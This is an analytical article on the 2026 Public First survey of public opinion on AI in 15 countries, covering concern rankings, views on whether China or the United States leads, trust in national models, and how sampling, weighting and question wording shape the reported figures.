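# The 2026 Public First survey of 15 countries: AI development among the public's top concerns

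## The survey and its main results

The 2026 Public First survey is an international opinion poll on artificial intelligence (AI). Public First, a research consultancy in London, published it in June 2026 after questioning more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third of respondents placed AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. It ranked ahead of immigration and migration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*.

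AI became a regular subject of opinion polls after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. ChatGPT answers questions and writes text on request. It runs on a model, which is a program that learns from huge amounts of text. By 2026, according to a projection that GZERO Media cites, the world was on course to spend over $2 trillion on AI in a single year. Public First therefore asked about hopes and fears, but also about which country is ahead in AI, whose models people trust, where their data should stay and whether development should pause.

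### Public First and its earlier polls

Public First runs polls for clients as well as studies under its own name. *New polling for Tools for Humanity* (Bezalel, 2026) describes an anonymous online poll for one client, the company behind the World digital-identity project. The questions covered scams, verification and how AI has changed people's time online. Public First belongs to the British Polling Council, an association of pollsters. It has no connection with Public First Action, an American political group that the AI company Anthropic backs.

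Public First's studies of opinion on AI began in Britain in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Dupont, Wride and Ali (2023), in *What does the public think about AI?*, reported on a nationally representative poll of 2,000 adults, about a third of whom had used ChatGPT. Among respondents, 63% said schools should ban AI tools during exams, 62% supported a new government agency to regulate AI models, and 30% thought a machine that could feel as humans do should have equal treatment.

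The firm ran four more polls for its 2024 round, this time in both Britain and the United States. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, published the American results in May 2024 in *Americans Divided on Whether AI Will Make Things Better or Worse* (2024) and presented them at an event on Capitol Hill. Among American adults, 32% expected AI to make their own lives better, 22% expected it to make them worse, and 33% expected no effect. The Center's director, Daniel Castro, hoped that public support would grow as more people used AI and saw that their worst fears had not come true. The British report, *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Ali and colleagues, 2024), came out that July with a foreword by one of his policy analysts.

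A later American study by Public First, *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), included questions on robots, self-driving cars and military drones. A group of questions headed "Nationalism" covered the use of foreign models and the race with China, and the slides showed some answers from other countries beside the American ones. The 2026 results that received the most news coverage came from questions developed from this group. The firm also repeated some questions over several rounds, asking Americans each year from 2024 to 2026 whether AI would make things better or worse for themselves, for society and for the next generation.

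### Fifteen countries, without China

*People around the world see a winner on AI* (Dahlkamp, 2026), published on 15 June by the American political news site Politico, was the first coverage of the 2026 survey. *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows* (Chen, 2026) followed a day later in the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper. The account by GZERO Media (2026), which belongs to the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group, is dated 22 June. The survey's results come from press reports, which give selected percentages instead of a full ranking.

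It is unclear who paid for the survey. Neither GZERO Media nor *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, an article on the European technology news site The Next Web, names a sponsor or gives fieldwork dates. The Center for Data Innovation was involved in the 2024 round, but that is no evidence that it was involved in this one. The sponsor's identity matters a little because sponsors, though they seldom affect the answers, may well influence which questions a survey includes and which results the press release reports.

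GZERO Media divides the 15 countries into advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States) and emerging ones (Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria, South Africa and Vietnam). The countries span five continents and include several of the world's most populous, but this does not show how well each national sample represents its country.

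Public First did not poll in China, as Chen noted, but it asked respondents elsewhere to compare China's AI with America's. This probably makes some difference to the results on trust, since respondents tended to trust models from their own country most, and the survey included people in America but not in China.

### AI development among the top concerns

Just over a third of respondents had AI development among their top concerns, but they could have more than one. The share who regard it as their single greatest concern cannot be larger than that and is very likely a good deal smaller. AI also did not come first, as GZERO Media's account opens with inflation, war and climate change and adds AI to them as a newcomer. It places immigration and migration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries below AI, but gives no percentages for these three issues.

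Respondents seem to have chosen the issues from a list (a closed-list question), since few people would volunteer "geopolitical rivalries" in their own words. The results of such a question depend heavily on how long the list is and how many items each person may pick.

Any single figure for 15 countries also depends on how the pollster combines the national results. One common method is the country average, a mean that gives each country equal weight, so Singapore's six million people count as much as India's 1.4 billion. The press describes the figure as a third "of respondents", which suggests that Public First pooled everyone it questioned. If it questioned about the same number of people in each country, the two methods give almost the same result.

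Hardly anyone thought AI unimportant, whatever they meant by "concern". Flanders-China's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*, a summary of the South China Morning Post article for Belgian businesses, reports that 46% of respondents believed AI had already transformed the world and another 45% believed it would. Public First's report says that "AIs might be tools, but almost nobody treats them as a dishwasher." Someone who expects change on that scale could reasonably list AI among the big issues of the next five years without being sure that the change will be bad.

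The countries disagreed about whether AI would be bad for society. Dahlkamp reports that 31% of Americans thought AI would make society better and 40% thought it would make society worse, a net score of −9 (the percentage giving the positive answer minus the percentage giving the negative one). The United States and Canada had the most negative net scores of the 15 countries, and Nigeria had the most positive. Net scores make countries easy to compare, but they don't show how many people gave neither answer, which was 29% in the United States.

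Public First also reported that a majority in nearly every country supported a pause on AI development. This is one of the survey's hardest findings to judge, because the coverage gives neither the percentages nor the wording. The firm's earlier work also gives reason for caution. In 2024 Dupont and colleagues tested a range of AI policies on the British public, and a ban on new AI research was the only one that more people called a bad idea than a good one. A pause is milder than a ban, so both findings can be right. But support for slowing down also seems to weaken when people are asked to consider what rivals might do. When the same British respondents had to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if countries like China took the lead, they split almost evenly, 39% to 43%. According to Public First, Americans in 2025 were torn over whether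 slowing AI was possible, and over whether it would be worth doing if it let China take the lead. If the 2026 question left rivals out, support for a pause is probably weaker than the majorities suggest.

### Which country people think is ahead

Most newspapers led with the finding that, in 11 of the 15 countries, more people thought China was ahead in AI than thought the United States was. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam.

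The result came during an argument in Washington about how far to regulate AI, and Dahlkamp presents it in that light. Days earlier, President Donald Trump had said that the country was "leading China by a lot". David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, was warning that America could lose the race if new models needed official approval, as medicines do. The poll was awkward for both men because Canadians, Britons and the French put China ahead.

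The poll measures reputation, though, and not the technology itself, as The Next Web rightly says. The article cites Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field, for a gap of only a few percentage points between the best American and Chinese models on hard tests. Even so, American models led one ranking from the weeks of the survey, for building the visible parts of websites. Flanders-China lists a model from the Chinese company Alibaba in eighth place and one from Zhipu, also Chinese, in ninth. Anthropic's models held the other eight places in the top ten. The ranking covers a single, rather specialised task, but a member of the public who had seen it would hardly have concluded that China was ahead.

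The accounts differ on how many people did conclude it. The Next Web wrote that "a clear majority" in each of the 11 countries believed China was in front. Chen was more careful and gave the figure as "at least 40 per cent" for Canada, Britain and France. The fullest set of national results is the one that Wilkins, in *Consensus Grows That China Is Crushing the United States at AI*, gathered for the technology site Futurism, to which Dahlkamp's article adds a figure for Germany:

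| Country | US ahead (%) | China ahead (%) | Neither answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 51 | 24 | 25 |
| Mexico | 36 | 49 | 15 |
| United Kingdom | 26 | 44 | 30 |
| Canada | 27 | 40 | 33 |
| France | 27 | 40 | 33 |
| Germany | 23 | not reported | not reported |

The last column is 100 minus the sum of the first two. For the United States, Wilkins reports that the remaining 25% said they did not know. The three American figures add up to 100, so respondents seem to have had no option to say that the two countries were level.

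These figures show that China did not have a "clear majority" in at least four of the 11 countries. In Mexico, Britain, Canada and France, more people chose China than the United States, but fewer than half chose China. It may have had majorities in some of the other seven (Germany, Poland, Singapore, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa), but the press gives no figure for China there. The difference between a plurality and a majority matters most in Canada and France, where a third of people picked neither country. Wilkins calls the Canadian result "an outright bloodbath" for the United States, but China led by 13 points, and 60% of Canadians did not say it was ahead.

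The rise in China's reputation is also less certain than the headlines suggest. Opinion outside the United States may well have shifted. The 2025 slides describe international opinion as split over which country was ahead, and a year later China led in 11 of 15 countries. But the slides do not show that Public First surveyed the same countries both times. American opinion barely changed. According to Public First, just over a quarter of Americans believed in 2025 that China had already taken the lead, compared with 24% in 2026.

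A more serious difficulty comes from another American poll of the same month. Between 22 and 28 June 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, put a similar question to its national panel. According to its *Topline questionnaire* (2026), 12% said the United States was more advanced in AI, 36% said China was, 18% thought the two about equal and 33% were not sure. Pew's respondents therefore put China ahead by three to one, whereas Americans in the other poll put their own country ahead by two to one.

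Part of the difference must come from Pew letting people answer "about equal", which Public First apparently did not offer. But this cannot explain all of it. For the United States to go from Pew's 12% to Public First's 51%, nearly four-fifths of those who said "about equal" or "not sure" would have to choose America when pressed. An extra answer should also draw people away from both countries, yet China's share was about 50% higher in Pew's poll than in Public First's.

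A difference in who was questioned also explains little of the gap. Public First's respondents might use AI more than the average American does, but Pew Research Center found that only 16% of people who use chatbots named the United States, compared with 9% of everyone else, while 36% of both groups named China. Among Republicans and those who lean towards the party, 17% named the United States, which is also far below 51%.

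The remaining explanations are the wording and the questions that came before it. Perhaps people hear "leading" as a question about power and companies, and "more advanced" as one about the technology itself, but this is a guess. It does seem clear that the American figure of 51% to 24% depends heavily on how Public First asked. If Pew's version is closer to what Americans think, they are no exception among the Western countries in the survey, and their opinion is much like that of Canadians. The figures for the other countries could be just as sensitive, and there is no second poll from June to check them against.

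### Whose models people trust

Respondents who thought China was ahead did not necessarily want to use its products. Public First asked whether people trusted AI models from various countries and calculated a net score for each country, the percentage who trusted its models minus the percentage who distrusted them. Chen reports that Japan ranked first at +22, the United States second at +16, and China tenth at −8.

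Japan most likely came first because respondents were rating the country rather than its AI models, since few people outside Japan have ever used a Japanese chatbot. Someone who has never seen a Japanese model can still answer based on their opinion of Japanese cars or the Japanese government. The same must apply, to some degree, to the scores for China and the United States, though a great many people have also used American AI products.

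The Next Web reports that China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, so its net trust score of −8 reflects divided opinion rather than indifference. American models drew less distrust, with 19% of respondents outside the United States saying they did not trust them. If the net score of +16 describes roughly the same people, about 35% trusted American models and nearly half neither trusted nor distrusted them.

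The lack of a Chinese sample probably lowers China's score, but perhaps not by much. If −8 is a country average and Chinese respondents had given their own models a net score of +60, the average over 16 countries would be about −4, still below zero and well below the American figure.

The answers about data also showed distrust of foreign technology. The Next Web reports that over 75% of the people polled thought it important that their data stay in the country they live in. Governments that want home-grown AI can cite this as public support, and the article presents it as a clear endorsement of "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should control its own data and computing. But it is easy to call something important in a survey, and nobody seems to have asked these people whether they would pay more, or accept a worse chatbot, to keep their data in their country.

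Most of those who distrusted American models still used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which are made by the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outside the United States, 19% of respondents distrusted American models. If "most" means more than half of that group, at least about a tenth of respondents outside the United States regularly or occasionally use a product they say they do not trust. Some may have no good alternative in their own language or at the same price. Others may distrust the company with their data but still find its answers useful.

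## How the 15 national samples were drawn and combined

GZERO Media and the other outlets report how many people Public First questioned and where they lived, but not how it recruited and interviewed them. They also don't describe how the firm filled quotas to include enough of each group, weighted the answers, or combined the national results into a figure for all 15 countries. The best guide to these steps is how the firm has carried out its other polls.

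### Recruitment, quotas and interviews

Public First almost certainly conducted the interviews online, as it did for Public First (2023), a poll of 2,052 American adults, and for the British poll of 2,003 adults from the same month. It also polled 5,583 British adults in 2026 through what Walkden (2026), in *New Polling for Google UK*, describes as an "anonymous online survey". Public First could have sent interviewers door to door in Nigeria and India, but that costs far more, and the firm would probably have mentioned it.

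Pollsters have traditionally used either random or quota sampling, according to the British Polling Council's *FAQs About Polling*. In random sampling, a computer selects the people to interview. In quota sampling, each interviewer is told how many people of each kind to find, such as men over 65, and may question anyone who fits. Most polls now use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to answer surveys. Labour Together, a British political think tank, says in *Polling methodology* that most British pollsters buy respondents from several panels, apply quotas and then weight the results.

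Quotas can be coarse or fine. The British research group More in Common sets them for education, region, and "interlocked" age and sex, so it fixes the number of women aged 25 to 34, not just the totals for women and for that age group. Panel companies use software to track which quotas are unfilled and send invitations to fill them. On some panels, the software also decides which survey people get after they accept, so those fascinated by AI can't easily pick one about it. But panel members still chose to join a panel, which most people never do.

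Public First doesn't mention panels or quotas in its method statements. It very likely used both, since an online poll of the general public is hard to run without them. But readers can't tell which companies supplied the respondents in each country, or how well those companies cover places outside the big cities.

Online surveys can use probability samples, in which every member of the population has a known chance of being chosen, rather than self-selected ones. NatCen (2025), a British social research institute, recruits its panel through surveys of randomly chosen addresses, with a lot of effort put into getting an interview at each one. Pew Research Center recruits its American panel in much the same way and follows up with the members it draws for a survey, making up to six calls to those who answer by phone. In one survey in March 2025, 3,605 of the 4,045 members it drew took part.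 However, all of them had already agreed to join the panel, and many of the people Pew first approached had not, so even this method leaves some room for self-selection.

### Weighting

Weighting counts some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Public First uses a method called raking. Suppose, for example, that 40% of a sample have a degree but only 25% of the population do. Each graduate then counts as 25/40, or 0.625 of a person, and everyone else as 75/60, or 1.25. Raking then adjusts for region in the same way. This slightly upsets the balance on education, so the adjustments are repeated until the sample matches the population on every trait at once.

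The traits used for weighting differ between countries. In Britain, Bezalel writes, Public First weights by age, gender, region and social grade, a classification by occupation. *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US*, the firm's May 2024 survey of just over 1,000 people in each country, weighted its American sample by age, gender, region, ethnicity and education. The traits used for the other 13 countries in the 2026 survey are unknown. This missing information matters most for the emerging economies, where degrees are much more common among internet users than in the population as a whole. If Public First weighted those samples only by age, gender and region, graduates would still be heavily overrepresented.

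### Sampling error

Two samples from the same population give slightly different results by chance. Pollsters express this as a margin of error, which for a simple random sample is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. If the pollster repeated the survey many times, the result would fall within this margin of the true figure 95% of the time. The margin is widest when p is 50%. The 18,000 respondents come to an average of 1,200 in each country, which gives these margins:

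| Group | Respondents | Margin near 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 countries | 18,000 | ±0.7 |
| One country | 1,200 | ±2.8 |
| Young adults in one country | 130 | ±8.6 |

Public First probably aimed for similar numbers in each country. In its five-country poll for the London Defence Conference, samples ranged from 2,007 people in the United States to 2,082 in Germany, although the United States has about four times as many inhabitants (Public First, 2026). The 15 national samples may still have differed in size. If the firm questioned 2,000 people in both Britain and the United States, the other 13 samples would average just under 1,100, with a margin of error of ±3.0 points.

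The margin of error on the difference between two countries is about ±4 points, which is larger than either country's own margin but smaller than the two combined. Asked which country was ahead in AI, 44% of Britons and 40% of Canadians chose China, so the two countries may not differ on this question. China's 13-point lead over the United States among Canadians is well outside the margin of error.

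Results for young people are much less certain. Dahlkamp reports that Americans aged 18 to 24 gave AI's effect on society a net score of +4 in 2025 and −13 in 2026. About one American adult in nine is that age, so a sample of 1,200 would include roughly 130 of them. A net score has a wider margin of error than a single percentage, and a change between two years has a wider one still. If each year's sample included 130 young people, and they gave a positive or negative answer about as often as other Americans, the margin on this 17-point fall is about ±21 points, so the true change could be anything from a slight rise to a fall of nearly 40 points. Young people in Britain moved the same way, which makes it less likely that the fall is pure chance, but its size remains very uncertain.

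Weighting widens all of these margins, because a few people with large weights can sway the result. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an American survey of 1,330 adults, reports a design effect of 1.68. Its weighted sample is therefore only as precise as a simple random sample of about 790 people, and its margin grows from ±2.7 points to ±3.5. The same design effect would widen the ±2.8-point margin for one of Public First's countries to ±3.7.

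These calculations assume a probability sample, which the pollster draws at random from the whole population. In an opt-in panel, nobody knows what chance each person had of taking part, and people who never go online had none. The margin of error then shows roughly how much the result would vary by chance if the pollster surveyed the same panels again. It doesn't measure how much the people on those panels differ from everyone else.

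That distance can come from coverage, when the method cannot reach some people at all, or from self-selection, when the people who choose to answer differ from those who don't. The error from poor coverage is easy to write down:

coverage error = share missed × (result among people reached − result among people missed)

Suppose, in a hypothetical country, that a panel cannot reach 40% of adults. If 70% of the adults it can reach are hopeful about AI and 50% of the others are, the poll will show 70% when the true figure is 62%. This eight-point error is nearly three times the sampling margin for a sample of 1,200. It would be just as large with a million respondents, because it depends only on the share of adults the panel cannot reach and how much their views differ from those of the adults it can.

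Self-selection can distort results even in countries where nearly everyone is online. Fetzer, an economist at the University of Warwick, found signs of this in the British Election Study's panel, where repeat participation may have tilted the sample towards people who wanted to leave the European Union. Before the 2015 British general election, most polls showed the two main parties about level, but the Conservatives won by more than six points. An inquiry mainly blamed unrepresentative samples. According to REF 2021, the national assessment of British university research, the inquiry led to changes in the polling industry's rules.

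The British Polling Council defends quotas by saying their record shows they can be just as reliable as random sampling. That is a fair point, but the record comes largely from elections, where pollsters learn within days how wrong they were and can change their methods. They have no equivalent result against which to check an estimate of how many people in Indonesia worry about AI.

### People whom online panels miss

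In India, Indonesia, Nigeria and South Africa, an online panel misses everyone without regular internet access. These people are more often poor, rural and old than those the panel reaches, and in India and Nigeria they are more often women. The panel also misses people who cannot read the questionnaire's language well, and people who ration their phone data and would not use it for surveys.

The French polling company Ipsos, which runs several large international surveys on AI, has the same problem. It has said that its online samples in many emerging economies, including Indonesia and South Africa, are more urban, educated and connected than the population. In a 2026 survey for Google whose countries include Nigeria and South Africa, Ipsos (2026) took respondents from its own panel, from partners' panels and from "river sampling", which recruits people while they are browsing other websites.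 It notes that the sample "does not rely on a population frame in the traditional sense", meaning there was no list of the population to draw from. The American respondents came from KnowledgePanel, which Ipsos recruits from randomly chosen addresses, so anyone comparing the United States with Nigeria in that survey is also comparing two kinds of sample.

An earlier Google survey gives an idea of how large the effect can be. In the autumn of 2025, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 adults online in each of 21 countries. Only 6% of respondents in India and 5% in Nigeria knew nothing about AI tools, compared with 27% in France. Most Nigerians who know nothing about AI were probably not on the panel, since it is hard to believe that they make up a smaller share of all adults than their French counterparts do. Indians and Nigerians who are online may well also take more interest in AI than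 the French do.

Weighting cannot fix this, because it can only give more weight to people already in the sample. More in Common mentions the same problem with Britons over 75. Fewer of them use the internet, and those who have joined an online panel may not be typical of the rest. A poll with too few old people from rural Nigeria can give extra weight to those it has, but they will be people who have a smartphone and a data plan and regularly fill in questionnaires. Public First's results for the emerging economies are therefore best read as the views of internet users there, and probably the keener ones. This could explain some of the difference in hopefulness between emerging and advanced economies.

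Pew's international surveys avoid most of this by going to people's homes. For Pew Research Center (2025), interviewers spoke to people face-to-face in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, six of Public First's seven emerging economies, and by telephone in Canada, France, Germany, Japan and Britain. Pew's samples are no bigger than Public First's. Its 2026 round covered 42,151 people in 36 countries, or about 1,170 in each. The two organisations' figures for India have roughly the same sampling margin, but Pew's are much better evidence of what Indians think, because its sample could include a villager without a phone.

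The 36 countries include all of Public First's except the United States, where Pew has its own panel, and Vietnam. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports Pew's findings on AI for 37 countries, presumably these 36 and the United States. This leaves only Vietnam without a Pew sample for comparison, which is unfortunate because its respondents were among the most hopeful in the Public First survey.

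Face-to-face interviews also have weaknesses. People may answer an interviewer in their home more politely or cautiously than they would answer online. Reaching everybody also means asking people about AI when they have never used it. Gallup, an American polling company, is adding questions about AI to its World Poll of more than 140 countries in 2026, and it was still checking whether non-users could answer them meaningfully. Pew's standards have also changed over time, and Pew Research Center (2026) leaves out some past results, often because the older samples were less representative than recent ones. Still, unlike an online panel, face-to-face interviews provide at least some evidence about people who know little about AI, even if their answers are awkward.

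### Combining the countries

A pollster can combine 15 national results in several ways. It can pool all the respondents, as in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Demanding Results* (2025), a 34-country poll on international cooperation. It can average the national results, counting each country equally; the totals in the 21-country Google survey match this kind of average. It can weight each country by its population. Or it can report the median, as Pew Research Center (2025) does, which is the middle value when the national percentages are ranked.

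The choice can greatly change the result. Suppose, using invented percentages and rounded real populations, that AI is named as a top concern by 40% of people in each of the eight advanced economies (0.8 billion people in total) and 30% in each of the emerging economies other than India (1 billion in total). Suppose also that the figure in India, which has 1.4 billion people, is either 20% or 50%.

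| Method | Result if India is at 20% | Result if India is at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Country average | 35% | 37% |
| Counting by population | 28% | 41% |
| Median country | 40% | 40% |

With India at 20%, the three figures range from 28% to 40%, though all are correct summaries of the same 15 results. The country average is "just over a third", as in the real survey, but only about a quarter of the people in these countries share the concern. Changing India's result by 30 points moves the country average by two points and the population-weighted figure by 13, but does not change the median.

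Public First probably pooled national samples of similar size. If so, each Singaporean respondent represents about 5,000 people and each Indian respondent more than a million. The pooled results would then reasonably describe a typical country among the 15, but not their combined population.

Weighting the countries by population would also cause problems. India has about 44% of the 15 countries' inhabitants, so its roughly 1,200 respondents would carry 44% of the weight. The margin of sampling error on the combined figure would nearly double, from ±0.7 to about ±1.3 points. Nearly half of the coverage error in India would also enter the combined figure, and India is one of the countries where online panels miss the most people. For this survey, the national results are more useful than any combination of them.

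Whichever of these methods is used, the combined results represent only the 15 countries surveyed, which have about 3.2 billion inhabitants, roughly two-fifths of humanity. China is the largest country missing, and the survey also covered no country in the Middle East and none of the world's poorest. Public First chose the countries instead of drawing them at random, so the margin of error of ±0.7 points does not apply to the other three-fifths. Headlines about the survey nevertheless used the phrases "people around the world" and "the world thinks". Pollsters often write this way too. Ipsos (2026) puts the word "Global" above the main figures of its AI Monitor, which covers 32 countries. The Rockefeller Foundation also uses the word in its report, but states that it refers only to the 34 countries it polled.

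## How the question shapes the ranking

The press accounts report the result of the concerns question but not its exact wording, the number of issues on the list, how many each person could choose or where the question came in the questionnaire. No account gives a fuller description than GZERO Media, which writes that respondents "ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years". The missing details should be in Public First's data tables. Walkden says that the firm abides by the rules of the British Polling Council, which require members to publish their questions word for word and in the order they asked them.

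### How many issues people could choose

If people must each choose *k* issues from a list of *m* and everyone chooses at random, about *k*/*m* of them will pick any given issue. That is 33% for five choices from 15 issues and 15% for three choices from 20.

The average score is still *k*/*m* when people choose carefully, because each respondent ticks *k* of the *m* issues. An issue's popularity therefore shows only in how far its score is above or below that average.

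| Issues each person chooses | Average score, list of 10 | Average score, list of 15 | Average score, list of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7% | 5% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| 5 | 50% | 33% | 25% |

Assuming "just over a third" means 34%, AI was chosen more than twice as often as the average issue if respondents picked three issues from a list of 20. If they picked five from 15, it was chosen about as often as the average issue, and if they picked five from 10, it was chosen less often.

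The reported ranking makes some of these combinations unlikely. Inflation, war and climate change apparently all scored higher than AI's 34%, so the four scores add up to more than 136%, and respondents must have been able to choose more than one issue. Five choices from 10 issues is also unlikely, because the ten scores would have to add up to 500%. If AI came fourth, AI and the six issues below it could supply at most 238 points, so the top three would need to average about 87%. Three choices from 20 issues and five from 15 both fit the published results, but AI would look like a leading concern in the first case and a middling one in the second.

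Other surveys show how much scores depend on the number of issues people can choose. In Ipsos' *What Worries the World?* (2026), a monthly survey in 30 countries, people choose three worries from a list of about 18, so the average worry scores around 17%. The Office for National Statistics, the British government's statistics agency, lets people choose as many important issues as they like, and 88% chose the cost of living, 78% the National Health Service and 59% immigration. Those three scores add up to 225%. If people could choose only three issues, the scores for the whole list could add up to no more than 300%, so at least some of the three would almost certainly have been much lower. Public First's "just over a third" therefore doesn't show that people care less about AI than Britons do about immigration.

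Careless answers also push scores towards the average. If a share *c* of respondents tick at random and the rest would give an issue a score of *s*, the poll will show

observed score = (1 − c) × s + c × k/m

If everyone chose five issues from 15 and a fifth of respondents chose at random, an issue that only 5% of careful respondents would choose would score 11%, and one that 60% would choose would score 55%. AI's score would hardly change, because it is already close to the average of a third. If everyone chose three issues from 20, the random answers would lower AI's score, which would be about 39% among careful respondents alone. So careless answers need not have exaggerated concern about AI, though they would make minor issues look more important than they are.

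The order of the list can also matter, since people who skim a long list may stop once they have found enough acceptable answers. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) includes the order of the alternatives among the features of a question that can affect the results. Pollsters usually shuffle the options for this reason. In its June 2026 questionnaire, for instance, Pew Research Center (2026) switched the order of "more jobs" and "fewer jobs" in a question about AI's effects, but always kept "not sure" last. Shuffling gives every issue an equal chance of appearing near the top, though people may still favour the options there. Public First may well have shuffled its list too.

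### What a list does to the answers

People can recognise an issue on a list more easily than they can think of one unaided in answer to an open question. The list also shows them what kind of answer the pollster has in mind. Someone who thinks of "concerns" as prices and crime might not otherwise realise that a technology could count.

Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott measured this effect in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, published in *Science* in 1987. They randomly divided roughly 350 Americans into two groups and asked one group an open question about the most important problem facing the country. They asked the other group the same question but offered four possible answers: the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion and pollution. They picked these four because people rarely volunteered them, and they told the second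 group that they could name a different problem if they preferred. Only 2% of the first group named any of the four, compared with 60% of the second.

A second experiment in the same article is closer to the case of AI because it involved a new technology. Schuman and Scott asked people to name the most important national or world event or change of the previous half-century. About 1% of those asked the open question mentioned the invention of the computer. When the computer was on a list with the Second World War, the Vietnam War, the assassination of President Kennedy and the exploration of space, 30% chose it, more than any other item.

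Pew Research Center describes a similar test in its guide to writing questionnaires. After the 2008 American presidential election, it asked voters which one issue had mattered most in deciding their vote. Half answered in their own words, and the other half heard five issues but could still name another. In the first group, 35% said the economy, compared with 58% in the second. Answers that were not among the five issues came from 43% of the first group and 8% of the second.

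| Test | Answer | Open question (%) | With a list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuman and Scott, problems | Public schools | 1 | 32 |
| Schuman and Scott, problems | Pollution | 1 | 14 |
| Schuman and Scott, events | Invention of the computer | 1 | 30 |
| Pew, reasons for vote | The economy | 35 | 58 |
| Pew, reasons for vote | War in Iraq | 5 | 10 |
| Pew, reasons for vote | Health care | 4 | 8 |
| Pew, reasons for vote | Energy policy | under 1 | 6 |

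Every issue in the table scored higher when voters chose from a list. The economy, which many voters already named without one, rose by a factor of 1.7, while public schools rose by a factor of nearly 30. A list therefore changes the ranking as well as the percentages, because the largest relative gains go to issues that people accept as important but seldom bring up themselves.

AI development is probably one of these issues, as are energy security and "geopolitical rivalries". All three would have gained from appearing on a list, so the list does not obviously explain AI's lead over the other two. Immigration is different, because people in Europe and North America bring it up readily. Of the three comparisons GZERO Media reports, AI's lead over immigration is the most likely to disappear in an open question.

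Open questions can also miss some concerns, although an experiment by Geer (1991), *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?*, found that on balance the answers reflect what matters to people. Schuman and Scott's respondents surely knew about computers in the 1980s, and many thought them hugely important once somebody mentioned them. The words "event or change" had probably made them think of wars and assassinations. In the same way, "the most important problem facing the country" may lead people to think of whatever the government is currently failing at, so they could leave out AI even if they worry about it.

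Public First's figure is best read as the share of people who agree that AI is among the big concerns when they see it on a list. The share who would have named it unprompted must be smaller, but these experiments can't show how much smaller, because they used lists of four or five issues and allowed only one answer, whereas Public First's list was very likely longer and allowed several.

A rating question would have produced a much higher figure. When Fox News asked American registered voters about AI directly, 66% said they were concerned, and they didn't have to drop another worry to say so. Minderoo's *AI attitudes report* (2026), from an Australian philanthropic foundation, found that more than half of 2,010 Australians rated each of ten issues important, even genetic engineering, which came last at 54%. Ratings show how many people care about an issue at all, but Public First's kind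 of question is better for finding out what they care about most, since it forces them to leave something out.

### Overlapping options

Fewer people choose an issue when the list includes a similar one. Suppose 60% of people would tick "the economy" if it were on the list. If the pollster replaces it with prices, jobs and housing, and each of these people ticks only the one that worries them most, each item might score 20%. AI, at 34%, would then move ahead of all three without anyone changing their mind. Some people would use a spare choice to tick a second economic item, which would usually make the drop smaller but not eliminate it.

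Two of the three issues that AI beat may have lost votes to overlapping issues on the list. GZERO Media's account implies that war was an option. If so, people worried about Russia or about China and Taiwan could easily have chosen it instead of "geopolitical rivalries". Energy security overlaps with inflation through fuel bills, with climate change through fossil fuels, and with war through the supply of oil and gas. A single item called "international conflict" or "energy and the climate" might have beaten AI easily. No issue in the press accounts overlaps as closely with immigration, so its comparison with AI is fairer in this respect, although it is the weakest of the three when it comes to the effect of using a list.

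AI could also have lost votes to issues that overlap with it. In Minderoo's survey, AI came eighth out of ten issues, with 68% calling it important. The future of employment (83%), misinformation and fake news (80%) and companies collecting personal data (79%) ranked higher, and all three are partly about AI. People rated each issue separately, so they could call all of them important. If they had been allowed only three choices, a person who fears that AI will take their job might have chosen employment and left AI out. It is unclear whether Public First's list included unemployment or misinformation. If it did, the result understates how many people worry about what AI will do. If AI was the only technology on the list, it could have drawn votes from people with very different worries about technology, from deepfakes to killer robots.

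Open questions have the same problem, because someone has to sort the answers into categories. Gallup asked people in 107 countries to name their country's most important problem, and in the median country 23% named the economy. Adding the 3% who mentioned affording food and shelter raises the figure to 26%. Gallup used 12 main categories, and in Northern America a median of 16% gave an answer that fitted none of them. An answer such as "robots taking our jobs" could go under work or a technology category, and AI's score would depend on which the coders chose.

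### Five years ahead

Public First asked about the next five years, which probably moved AI up the ranking of concerns. Rent and food prices are problems now, and some people will hope they have eased by 2031, but hardly anyone expects AI to have gone away by then. A respondent could easily name prices as their biggest worry now and AI as one of their biggest for the next five years.

People expect AI to affect them more in future than it has so far. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), 54% said that products and services using AI had profoundly changed their daily lives in the past three to five years, while 66% expected such a change in the next three to five. The 12-point gap cannot be applied directly to a question about concerns, since people might welcome a profound change, but it suggests that AI ranks higher when a question asks about a longer period. Climate change should also rank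 higher, and perhaps energy security, while inflation and immigration are more likely to fall.

Nobody seems to have tested this by asking half a sample about today and the other half about the next five years. Until someone does, it is risky to treat differences between Public First's ranking and polls about the problems "facing the country today" as changes in opinion. Still, governments deciding whether to regulate AI have good reason to ask what people expect to worry about over the next five years, because they are making policy for that period.

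It is also unclear from the reported wording whether people answered for themselves, their country or the world. A retired person might not expect AI to affect their own life but still count it among the main concerns for their grandchildren's country.

### Position in the questionnaire

Most of the survey questions reported in the news were about AI. If respondents answered these before the question about their concerns, they had just spent several minutes thinking about AI, and many would have been more likely to select it.

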